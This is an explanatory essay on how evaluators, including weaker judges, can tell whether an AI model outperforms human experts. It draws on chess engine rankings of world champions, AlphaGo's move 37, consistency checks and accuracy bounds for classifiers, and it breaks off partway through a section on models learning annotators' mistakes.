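# Judging whether a model surpasses top experts when experts are the only evaluators

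## Why experts may not see that they have been outperformed

Qualified professionals usually judge how well an AI model does professional work, such as reading a scan, translating a text or drafting a legal memo. This works well while the professionals are better than the model. It becomes less reliable as the model approaches the top expert, the best available human at the task, because a judge less skilled than the model may mistake a better answer for an error, and no one more skilled is available to correct the judge. Machine-learning researchers treat this as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at the skills a task needs.

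In chess, which does not have this difficulty, a model has demonstrably outplayed the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict how game records continue. The games came from an archive of about a billion that people played on the server Lichess in 2023. One network learned only from players rated 1,000 or less, and two others had caps of 1,300 and 1,500. The training data did not include board positions, rules or ratings. The networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 (elsewhere the paper gives a figure nearer 1,450 for the first), but the one capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap.

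The authors give an exact definition of surpassing one's demonstrators. Let f₁, …, f_k be the experts who produced the data, f̂ the trained model, and R(f) the average reward that f earns over a set of test situations. The model has surpassed its demonstrators when

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

so it has to do better than the best single expert in the data. An "expert" in this sense is any player in the archive. A player rated 1,000 is a casual one, and the result has no bearing on champions.

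A network trained to predict players' moves can outperform those players. It learns a probability for each move that averages over all the players. If it draws its moves at random from those probabilities, its reward is an average of the players' rewards, so it cannot exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this, then show that the network can do better at a lower sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable move. Near zero, it almost always plays the move that most players would have chosen, which amounts to a majority vote and removes blunders that differ from player to player. The average gain per move was small, about 2 percentage points in the estimated chance of winning, but at some positions it was above 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed because the games below 1,500 were less varied, and their measurements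 of move diversity fit that. They also warn that their results show only that a model can remove errors, and give no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the definition and add two more ways for a model to surpass its sources. It can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, provided that specialists write more about what they know. It can also combine facts that no single source contained together. For the majority-vote route, they simulated 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of an invented set of facts. A model trained on the experts' writings answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. This required the experts' errors to be independent, and the researchers concede that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

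Both groups could tell who was better without asking the demonstrators. Abreu and colleagues had written the true facts. Zhang and colleagues had each network play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, whose ratings they had calibrated beforehand. The results determined each network's rating, so nobody had to judge individual moves. If players rated 1,000 had been the judges instead, a panel voting on each move might well have approved, since the network played what most of them would have played. A single grader would have marked the network down in exactly the positions where he would have blundered himself. The panel, however, could not have rewarded a good move that nearly all its members misjudged.

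In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines researchers in 1970 who want to track the progress of chess programs. The program Mac Hack VI wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters, so the researchers ask grandmasters to grade its moves. The grades would rank programs about right for decades. By the late 1990s they would begin to fail, because the moves that grandmasters choose are not always the ones that win. A decade later, with every engine better than the best humans, Manheim thinks the grades would be meaningless. Even a grandmaster who played against the engines might not be able to tell a slightly superior one from a vastly superior one. Chess programmers avoid this problem by playing engines against one another.

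Medicine has no tournament to show that a model has surpassed the experts. Manheim gives the example of a model that detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. If the radiologists' reading is the standard, this counts as a false alarm and lowers the model's score. The patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, but the score is corrected only if somebody checks. The problem is worse for treatment, because doctors would reject a prescription that looks wrong to them, so the recovery that might have proved it right would never happen.

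This thought experiment is persuasive about the direction of the problem but less so about its size. "Meaningless" is probably too strong, because a judge weaker than the players can still provide some information about them. Researchers have, for example, ranked chess champions using programs weaker than the champions.

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, reviews psychological research on what he calls the flawed evaluator. People who judge expertise mostly have gaps in their own, and the gaps that hide their incompetence from themselves also keep them from recognising genius and superior ideas in others. Crowds do not always help, because a vote misleads when too few people can identify the best idea. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* describes how team members quickly spot the weak members' errors, while the best member's decisions look like possible mistakes because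 the others lack the knowledge behind them. *Pseudoexpertise* traces the worry to Plato's *Charmides*, where only a real doctor can unmask a false one.

It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to top experts. Dunning's review builds on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that poor performers overrate themselves. Critics call the effect a statistical artefact, because people at the bottom of a scale can only overrate themselves and people at the top can only underrate themselves. When Powell raises this objection in the interview *David Dunning*, Dunning cites a series of nine studies on the artefact and 25 years of later research. But that debate is about self-assessment, and the 1999 experiments tested Cornell students, so they are weak evidence about how a radiologist would judge slightly better radiology. Dunning advises consulting several experts, which helps to the extent that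 they have different gaps in their knowledge.

### The evidence and the claims

Most studies cannot judge a model by whether it wins games, so they rely on other signs of its true quality, meaning how good its answers really are, whether or not anyone can observe it. They often score the model against a reference standard, which is a set of labels, answers or judgements, usually from experts. The model's agreement score is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the standard. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen describes such labels as a stand-in for the experts themselves, who stop being the gold standard once a model surpasses them. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) scored language models by their match with labels from highly qualified annotators. This design treated the annotators as right by definition, so a model could at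 best equal them.

When a question has no single correct answer, researchers may convene an expert panel and let its ratings or votes settle the matter. In a blind pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two answers without knowing who or what wrote them, and the model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. This rate depends on how ties are counted. A model with 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 45%, or 55% if each tie counts as half a win. A rubric is a list of criteria with points, which experts write in advance and a grader then applies to each answer. The grader is often an AI judge, a language model with its own biases. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 favoured its own answers with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one.

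Outcome resolution scores a judgement by what later happened, such as whether a tumour appeared, regardless of what experts thought at the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly sorts training feedback into human answers for each item, human criteria that apply to many items, and observable consequences in an environment. Consequences don't carry over the limits of the people who write the answers and criteria, though somebody still has to choose which consequence to count.

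People use this evidence to support three claims of different strength, which the word "superhuman" tends to blur. To show that a model is better than the average qualified professional, a study needs a fair sample of professionals doing the same tasks. Showing that it is better than the top expert is harder, because somebody first has to find that expert and the test has to allow for higher scores than theirs. Manheim uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the top expert, and showing that requires a scale that still measures differences above the highest human score. Chess ratings provide such a scale, but an exam on which the best people and the model both get full marks does not. The accident record of self-driving cars does not provide one either. Manheim points out that the cars keep to the speed limit, so the record cannot show whether they would stay safer than people at much higher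 speeds.

Even the lowest standard, the average human's score, depends on which puzzles are used. A commenter on *Superhuman isn't well specified*, a LessWrong post, notes that average crowd workers scored about 76% on the training puzzles of the ARC-AGI test and about 64% on its evaluation puzzles, so a model can gain twelve points on "the average human" through the choice of baseline. The same discussion includes a sensible suggestion to replace the general question of whether a model is superhuman with narrower ones, except in clear-cut cases like chess.

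Whether a model can surpass experts also depends on whether their opinion is evidence about the answer or largely determines it. A cancer is present or absent whatever radiologists think, and their reading is evidence about it. But there is little for a news source's neutrality to consist in apart from the considered judgement of informed people. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) firmly takes this view. It presents AI judges that reproduce expert consensus on the source quality and neutrality of political content about as closely as the experts agree among themselves, and argues that structured expert reasoning captures distinctions that neither crowd labels nor a model's self-assessment can reproduce. On such a task, a model might predict the consensus better than any one expert does, but it can hardly be more correct than the consensus. There may also be little consensus to predict,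 since *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends to experts an argument first made about ordinary annotators, that disagreement can reflect real differences of interpretation rather than error.

Much professional work involves both matters of fact and matters that depend partly on expert opinion. In a legal memo, it is a matter of fact whether a cited judgment contains the passage attributed to it, but how well the memo weighs the client's risks is partly for good lawyers to decide. The claim that a model has surpassed lawyers is therefore clear for citation accuracy but needs explaining for the weighing of risks.

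### What an agreement score can hide

Take a task where each question has two possible answers and one is correct. The reference standard is right in a share r of cases, the model in a share a, and their errors are independent. They give the same answer when both are right, which happens in a share ar of cases, or when both are wrong, which happens in a share (1 − a)(1 − r). The agreement score is therefore

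ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

The table below shows the scores when the expert reference is right 90% of the time. All rows except the last assume independence.

| Who answers | True accuracy | Errors | Agreement score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another expert | 0.90 | independent of the reference | 0.82 |
| A better model | 0.95 | independent of the reference | 0.86 |
| A perfect model | 1.00 | none | 0.90 |
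| A worse model | 0.85 | repeats every error of the reference | 0.95 |

The perfect model loses a point every time the reference is wrong, so a reader who takes 1.00 as a perfect score will think the model errs in one case out of ten. This is hidden superiority, where a model is better than the experts but the evaluation does not show it. The worse model is wrong on the 10% of cases where the reference is wrong and on another 5%, but it disagrees with the reference only on that 5%. It therefore scores 0.95, above the perfect model and far above the second expert, who is more accurate than it is. This is false superiority, where an evaluation places a model above the experts when it is not better than they are.

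If a model has accuracy a, the reference has accuracy r, and both are wrong on a share q of cases, their agreement score is a + r − 1 + 2q, whether or not their errors are independent. For given accuracies, each percentage point of shared errors therefore adds two points to the score. With a reference that is 90% accurate, a score of 0.86 fits both a model with 95% accuracy and independent errors and a model with 76% accuracy that repeats all the reference's errors. We can't tell these models apart from the score without knowing something about q, so methods for bounding an accuracy that nobody observes have to start from this problem. Similarly, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) has to assume a form of independence to estimate a model's accuracy against human labels from its score against machine-made labels and the rate at which the two sets of labels match.

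Reporting the second expert's 0.82 helps a little. Readers can see that competent people score in the eighties, so the better model's 0.86 no longer looks like a shortfall. But a model that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other may be more accurate than they are, or may just be closer to the common opinion, errors included. Huyen cites an example from the benchmark MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's in 85% of cases, while people agreed with each other in 81%. This supports using GPT-4 as a substitute for a human rater, but it does not show that GPT-4 was the better judge.

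The less experts agree on the correct answer, the less a test based on their answers can distinguish better performers from worse ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the label that most doctors would choose as correct, and models another doctor as a biased coin that lands on this label with probability p, so the doctor's expected accuracy is p. If 90% of doctors agree, another doctor will almost certainly match the majority in at least 80 cases out of 100. If only 60% agree, the chance of that is less than 2 in 100,000, and the doctor's expected score of 60% is not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

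In a test on 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists supplied the majority label, and three others and several models were scored against it with F1, a measure that falls with both missed findings and false alarms. For support devices visible on the image, where the five agreed, the three radiologists reached 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the five split three to two, the radiologists dropped to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76. An average over all cases would have combined the radiologists' large lead on the unanimous cases with the models' spurious lead on the split ones, so the paper recommends reporting results separately by how far the reference experts agreed. This helps expose weak models but does less to identify strong ones. The framework treats the majority's answer as correct, so a model that saw what most radiologists miss would lose points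 even on the unanimous cases.

Using AI judges does not eliminate shared errors and may add some. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human raters and models judged whether later research had resolved past questions in astronomy. The two human raters barely agreed (κ = 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Two frontier models from different vendors reached 0.60 with each other, and every pair of models agreed more strongly than any pairing of a model with a human. The sample was only 90 items, and we cannot tell from the models' agreement alone whether they were right or shared the same errors.

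### What a pass can certify

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formally models the flawed evaluator. Its one axiom is that an agent's behaviour depends on an input only through what the agent perceives of it. This is written E ∘ P, where P turns the input into a percept and E turns the percept into a reply. Two inputs that produce the same percept must therefore get the same reply. An agent's partition sorts all inputs into cells, each holding the inputs that the agent cannot tell apart. An evaluator's verdict is a reply, so it cannot vary within a cell of the evaluator's partition. If the correct verdict varies within a cell, the evaluator must wrongly accept or reject some answer.

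If an examinee cannot distinguish two inputs that its evaluator can, and no single reply is acceptable for both, it will fail on at least one of them once the evaluator tries both. If it can distinguish every input that the evaluator can, it discriminates well enough to pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. The same is true of an examinee that makes many finer distinctions, and the two can give identical replies throughout. A pass therefore establishes a minimum for the examinee's ability to discriminate, but no maximum. It also does not show whether the evaluator was adequate, because a pass from a judge too coarse for the task looks the same as one from an adequate judge.

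Mahran's worked example uses twenty solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer, sends out a solution, and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from what it sent. An examinee that reads both the answer and the reasoning and one that reads only the answer can pass all twenty trials with the same replies. A longer rubric does not help if it still covers only the final answer. Harder questions do not help either, because they demand more of the examinee without enabling the judge to distinguish more.

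By the same reasoning, adding an expert to a panel lets it distinguish more cases only if the new member can tell apart two cases that no existing member could. Ten specialists with the same training and the same blind spot can distinguish no more cases than one of them could alone.

The theorem concerns only discrimination, the ability to tell inputs apart. Competence requires more than this, since a program that merely copies its input tells every input apart and can do nothing else. So the theorem cannot show that any model has surpassed the experts, only that a certain kind of evaluator could not have noticed if one had. It also establishes that a sharper examinee can look like the evaluator's equal, not that a given model will. The theorem's cells are exact, whereas real perception comes in degrees. A coarser examinee is guaranteed to be caught only if the test includes both members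 of a pair that the examinee confuses, which nobody can ensure when there are millions of possible inputs. Finally, the bound applies to the evaluator in use, and adding another can change the outcome. In the example, when a second observer reads only the reasoning, the examinee that reads both parts can still pass all twenty trials before the two observers together, but the one that reads only the answer cannot.

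## How weaker judges fared with stronger players in chess and Go

Games let researchers test a weak judge. A program can score the moves of players who would normally beat it, and a stronger program can later score the same moves to check the first program's scores. Computer scientists did this with the world chess champions, and the weak program did better than many chess players expected.

### Ranking the world champions with Crafty

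*Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used the program Crafty to compare fourteen world champions, from Steinitz to Kramnik. Crafty's rating was about 2,620, while recent champions have had ratings near 2,800. A player with a 200-point advantage should score about 75% against the weaker player.

Crafty examined 1,397 games from title matches, more than 37,000 positions in all. It started at the twelfth move, because openings have improved so much over the years that earlier moves would have favoured the recent champions. In each position it searched twelve plies deep (a ply is one move by one side) and valued the resulting positions in pawns. A player's score was the average gap between the program's favourite move and the move played:

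mean loss = Σ |value of best move − value of move played| / number of moves.

Guid and Bratko left out positions where both moves gave one side an advantage of more than two pawns. A player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one, and a player who is losing may gamble.

Calm players get into fewer complicated positions and so have fewer chances to go wrong. To correct for this, the researchers measured each position's difficulty by having the chess program Crafty search it at depths from two plies to twelve. Whenever Crafty's first choice changed, they added the gap in value between its best and second-best moves to the difficulty score. A position therefore counted as difficult if the best move was hard to settle on and the choice mattered. They then calculated each champion's average error at each level of difficulty and used it to estimate the error expected if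 all the champions had faced the same mix of positions. Because the difficulty scores came from Crafty, a position it misread in the same way at every depth would have counted as easy.

| Champion | Mean loss (pawns per move) | Expected loss at equal difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capablanca | 0.1008 | 0.1110 |
| Kramnik | 0.1058 | 0.1053 |
| Karpov | 0.1275 | 0.1286 |
| Kasparov | 0.1292 | 0.1303 |
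| Fischer | 0.1383 | 0.1365 |
| Euwe | 0.1777 | 0.1745 |
| Steinitz | 0.2300 | 0.2219 |

Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, ranked first of the fourteen champions on the main measure, but he had also faced the easiest positions. After adjusting for difficulty, Kramnik ranked ahead of him. Steinitz ranked last both before and after this adjustment. Six champions in the middle of the ranking, including Fischer, had mean losses within 0.007 of a pawn of each other.

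The researchers tested Crafty's credibility in two ways. First, they compared the difference between opponents' errors in each game with the result and found a rank correlation of 0.89, so the player who erred less by Crafty's scoring usually got the better result. Second, they had Crafty score five stronger programs in games against leading humans. The programs lost between 0.0617 and 0.0904 pawns per move, less than any champion's average. The second test is weaker than it looks, because each program played only four to eight games, and chess programs may agree with Crafty because they all search in similar ways.

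### Why a weak judge can still rank

The computer scientist Søren Riis argued in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006) that the method only measured who played most like Crafty. Crafty would rank first by definition, and programs much stronger than Crafty would tend to rank in reverse order of strength. Riis gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty marked as errors. One was a bishop move by Kasparov against Short in 2001, which Riis considered crushing. Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not rank it among its twenty best moves.

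Riis also raised an objection that would apply even to a perfect judge. With perfect play, every chess position is won, drawn or lost, and all moves that keep a draw are equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a human, the best of these moves depends on that person's weaknesses. If so, an engine could not measure part of what made the champions great without taking their opponents into account.

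In a letter that ChessBase published with Riis's review, Bratko and Guid answered the more common complaint, that a program cannot rank players who are stronger than it is. Suppose that every position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the computer with probability c. Their errors are independent, and each inferior move is equally likely to be the one chosen by mistake. The computer then credits the player with the best move in a share of positions equal to

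p′ = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)/n.

With n = 1, this is the agreement-score formula for two possible answers. With more inferior moves, the player and the computer rarely choose the same one, so the second term shrinks. In the letter's example there are ten inferior moves, the computer is right 70% of the time, and three players are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their scores, measured by agreement with the computer, are 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three are too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is as strong as the computer gets no advantage from matching its strength.

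Under the formula, each extra point of true accuracy raises the credited share by c − (1 − c)/n points. This is positive whenever c is above 1/(n + 1), so with eleven moves to choose from, the judge only has to beat random choice. But a weaker judge needs many more positions to tell players apart. With the 70% computer, the gap between the first two players is twice its standard error after about 430 positions per player. A computer that was right only 20% of the time would shrink the gap from ten points to 1.2 and need about 8,300 positions per player.

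The computer is an imperfect reference standard, so a perfect player would lose points for disagreeing with it, matching it in only 70% of positions. Such a judge can rank Kramnik above Euwe, but not anyone above itself. Similarly, an expert panel that scores models against its own answers may rank them correctly but be unable to show that the best one has surpassed the panel.

### What stronger programs changed

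Chess programs' evaluations of individual positions vary widely. For one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca, ten program versions searching twelve plies gave values from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, a spread more than five times Capablanca's average loss per move. Further experiments could show whether such errors cancel out over thousands of moves.

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger program, a deeper search or more positions would probably not reverse the order of two players whose scores differed significantly. They compared the chess program Crafty's rankings of players at every search depth from two to twelve plies. Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz kept the same places at every depth. In 100 random samples of 500 positions each, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

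Guid and Bratko's 2011 follow-up, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, used stronger judges. It scored the same three players with Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, with more than 20,000 positions from the other champions as a control group. Every program ranked Capablanca first at every depth, followed by the control group, Euwe and Steinitz. Guid and Bratko also repeated the full comparison with Rybka 3, one of the strongest programs of the time. Capablanca and Kramnik again led at almost all depths, with Euwe and Steinitz last, but Kasparov now ranked above Karpov, and Fischer did significantly better than he had with Crafty. They accept that a program's style may affect the rankings to a limited extent.

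These results partly answer Riis's objections. Three other programs also put Capablanca well ahead, so his first place was not due to a quirk of Crafty's. But all four programs search and evaluate in broadly similar ways, so they could share a bias toward clear positions, and none of the reruns addresses Riis's point about drawn positions. Fischer's rise also fits Riis's complaint that Crafty missed some of the deepest moves.

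In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta were more cautious than the original researchers. The order of the champions varied with search depth, so they saw no reason to treat the order at twelve plies as definitive, although the top and bottom places seemed settled. They thought the evidence showed only that a weaker judge can rank some pairs of players, and with less confidence.

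Comparing a player's moves with a strong judge's choices can also mislead if the comparison doesn't account for the positions the player faced. At a 1979 tournament in Montreal, Karpov shared first place with Tal but matched Rybka 3's first choice in only 49.9% of positions, by far the lowest rate among the ten players. Regan's statistical model, which accounts for how close the alternative moves were in value, predicted a match rate of about 51% for the positions Karpov faced. His games had contained fewer obvious moves, and by this measure he had played to world-championship standard.

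Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, found another distortion when they ran Rybka 3 on about 150,000 games. In many kinds of events, players who were ahead by just half a pawn had average errors 60–70% higher than the same players in level positions. Regan and Haworth rescaled the errors because it seemed implausible that the players were playing that much worse. Guid and Bratko's two-pawn cut-off does not remove this effect, which would have counted against champions who were often slightly ahead. After the correction, the measure closely tracked players' ratings, which were an independent check because they came from game results. In games from 2006–2009, players rated around 2,700 lost 0.056 pawns per move and players rated around 1,600 lost 0.137, with only one small reversal among the twelve rating levels.

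Bratko and Guid's argument fails when the judge's errors favour one player. Suppose the computer is again right 70% of the time, but the second player, who is right 80% of the time, makes the same mistake as the computer in 15% of positions and errs alone in another 5%. He now matches the computer in 80% of positions, while the better player, whose errors are independent, still matches it in 63.3%. The weaker player therefore ranks higher, and adding positions only makes this wrong result look more certain. Similarly, Regan and colleagues note that the variance of measured errors depends on the covariance between the player's errors and the judge's, a term that disappears only if the two are independent.

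An expert panel is at more risk of this than Crafty was. Crafty had learned nothing from Capablanca, but a language model learns from the writings of the profession whose members grade it, so it may share their mistakes.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had traditionally considered this a poor exchange because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo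 five months earlier, was puzzled at first but soon called the move beautiful and said no human would play it.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, reported that one of the program's neural networks, trained on human games to predict what a person would play, gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway because the program also looked ahead and estimated its chances of winning, using what it had learned from playing against itself. It won the game, and the match by four games to one. Lee later called the move creative and beautiful, and DeepMind listed it among the moves that it said had overturned centuries of received wisdom.

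The experts at first doubted a strong move, as Manheim expected grandmasters to do when grading engines, but their doubt soon faded because they could watch the game continue and see what the stone was for. If they had graded the move on sight, without seeing what followed, as graders of a legal memo or a diagnosis usually do, they would have recorded it as a mistake.

However, winning one game is weak evidence that a particular move was good, since a player can win despite a mistake, and those who later praised the move already knew the result. The figure of one in 10,000 doesn't measure the move's quality either. DeepMind reported the same estimate for the move that turned the fourth game in Lee's favor, and that was the only game AlphaGo lost. A stronger program could examine the position more reliably than any commentator. By 2017 DeepMind had one, AlphaGo Zero, which beat the version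 that played Lee 100 games to 0.

### Looking for contradictions instead of right answers

A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a method of testing. They look for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between the true answers. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

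P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If the model violates this, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check does not show which. The person running the check needs to understand only P and Q, and can be far worse than the model at the task.

For chess, the researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human. When a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. They compared Leela's evaluations of rotated and mirrored versions of 200,000 such positions, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A beginner could recognise these as errors. A search that bred positions likely to cause failures found up to nine times as many of the serious failures as random sampling. On a wider set of checks, letting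 Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

The forecasting test checked whether the probabilities a model gave for an event happening and not happening added up to one, as they must. The model gave the two probabilities in separate queries, for example on whether women would make up more than half of the US Senate in 2035. Over 175 pairs of questions, the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases for GPT-4 and 52.6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the test can be run without knowing the future and works just as well on newer models.

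To test legal decisions, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. They then made ten altered versions of each suspect, changing only the criminal record so that it was clearly better or clearly worse. Lawyers who disagree about who deserves bail can still agree that an extra felony should not help a suspect get it. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

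Passing such tests proves much less than failing them. A program that called every chess position a draw would pass the rotation test, a forecaster who always said 50% would pass the probability test, and a judge who refused everyone bail would never treat a defendant more leniently for an extra crime. A model can also learn to pass a particular test. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failure rate on the probability test fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on a test of conditional probabilities.

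Failing a consistency check also doesn't show that a model is worse than people. Leela's evaluations contradict each other, yet it still beats every grandmaster. To argue from contradictions that a model isn't superior, a researcher would also need to know how often experts contradict themselves on the same questions, and how much the contradictions hurt performance. The checks can, however, refute the claim that a model's individual answers are safe to accept without further examination.

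*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. It measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make by betting against a forecaster's contradictory probabilities. Among the language models tested, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy when outcomes are years away, but the researchers had to wait for outcomes to establish the link, and it may not hold for a model trained to pass the checks.

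## Estimating accuracy beyond the annotators' own in text labelling

Consistency checks can show that a model makes mistakes, but not whether it makes fewer than people do. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) addresses that question for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. The true labels are assumed to be unknown, so a researcher has only the labels that the model and several annotators gave to the same items. The researcher can calculate an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy from how often they agree with one another, and a lower bound on the model's accuracy from how often it agrees with their combined label, usually a majority vote. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

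### The ceiling for the annotators

When two annotators are both right, they give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators tend to be right on the same items, because some items are easier than others. More exactly, when one annotator is right, any other is at least as likely to be right as usual. If annotators i and j have true accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ, then

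P(i and j agree) ≥ P(i and j are both right) ≥ aᵢaⱼ.

K annotators form K² ordered pairs, counting each annotator's pairing with himself. The average of aᵢaⱼ over all these pairs is the square of the annotators' average accuracy ā, so

ā ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs).

This strict ceiling includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which inflates it when there are only a few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate an approximate ceiling that leaves out these self-pairings. It is lower, but it can fall below the annotators' average accuracy. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on half the items. The approximate ceiling is then √0.5, or about 0.71, although their average accuracy is 0.75.

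The strict ceiling holds even if annotators are not right on the same items, so it is safer than the paper claims. On any item, the share of annotator pairs that agree is at least the square of the share of annotators who are right. The average of those squares across items is at least the square of the average share who are right.

### The floor for the model

When the combined label is right and the model agrees with it, the model is right too. When the combined label is wrong, agreement means that the model has repeated the mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the model gives the true label at least as often as any particular wrong one, a condition that even random guessing meets. With more than two categories, this has to include whichever wrong label the annotators chose on each item. It follows that

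P(model agrees) = P(both right) + P(model repeats the mistake)
≤ P(both right) + P(only the model is right) = the model's true accuracy.

The usual benchmark score, which treats the combined label as the truth, is therefore a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. In an example from the paper's appendix, the combined label is right on 70% of items. The model is right on 80% of those items and 60% of the rest, so its true accuracy is 74%, but it agrees with the combined label on only 68% of all items.

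The table below gives a worked example of both bounds for a two-category task in which every annotator is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent.

| | Three annotators | Nine annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy of the majority vote | 0.896 | 0.980 |
| Approximate ceiling for the average annotator | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Strict ceiling for the average annotator | 0.887 | 0.846 |
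| Floor for a model that is right 95% of the time | 0.856 | 0.932 |
| Floor for a perfect model | 0.896 | 0.980 |

With three annotators, even a perfect model only just passes the strict ceiling. The model that is right 95% of the time passes the approximate ceiling but not the strict one, so its superiority is hidden. With nine annotators, the vote is more accurate and the self-pairings matter less, so both models pass easily.

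### Coloured shapes, film reviews and sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues tested the bounds on generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, for which they knew the correct answers. Ten workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk named the most common of three colours in 100 pictures and the most common of five shapes in another 100. On average they were right 83.6% of the time for colour and 54.2% for shape. The researchers also trained two image-recognition networks for each task, a strong one on 512 generated pictures and a weak one on 128.

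Both assumptions held. When one worker was right about the shape, another was right 58.6% of the time, slightly more than usual. When the workers' combined answer about the shape was wrong, the strong network was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%. These shares match 17 and 11 out of 19, so they may be based on only 19 pictures. The strong network's lower bound exceeded both upper bounds with more than four annotators for colour and more than six for shape. The weak network was only slightly better than the workers at colours, and the bounds did not clearly separate them.

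Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on two language datasets. Labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank show how positive a sentence is, in two or five grades, and each item has three annotators. Labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus show whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item has five annotators.

| Task | Approximate ceiling | Strict ceiling | Best model and its floor | Confidence score |
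| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, two grades | 0.939 | 0.960 | StructBERT, 0.971 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, five grades | 0.660 | 0.790 | RoBERTa variant, 0.591 | none |
| Sentence pairs | 0.879 | 0.904 | SemBERT, 0.919 | 0.9999 |

The confidence score is a lower limit on the probability that the model really is better, given the number of items. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which caps the chance that a share measured on n items is too high by t or more at exp(−2nt²). For an error of two percentage points, this cap is 23% with the 1,821 two-grade sentiment items but 0.03% with the 10,000 sentence pairs. The published scores use the approximate ceiling. With the strict ceiling, the same formula would give SemBERT a score of about 0.7 and StructBERT no positive score.

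Even a secure certificate shows only that a model beats the average annotator. It cannot show that the model beats the annotators' majority vote, let alone a top expert. A model can beat the average annotator just by learning to predict that vote, much as the chess networks outplayed the people they learned from. Xu and colleagues cite Goldberg's similar finding from 1970 that a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions outperformed the experts on new cases.

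### When the model learns the annotators' mistakes

The floor depends on the model not repeating too many of the annotators' mistakes. With two categories, the agreement formula implies that the model's agreement score exceeds its true accuracy if the model repeats more than half of the combined label's errors.

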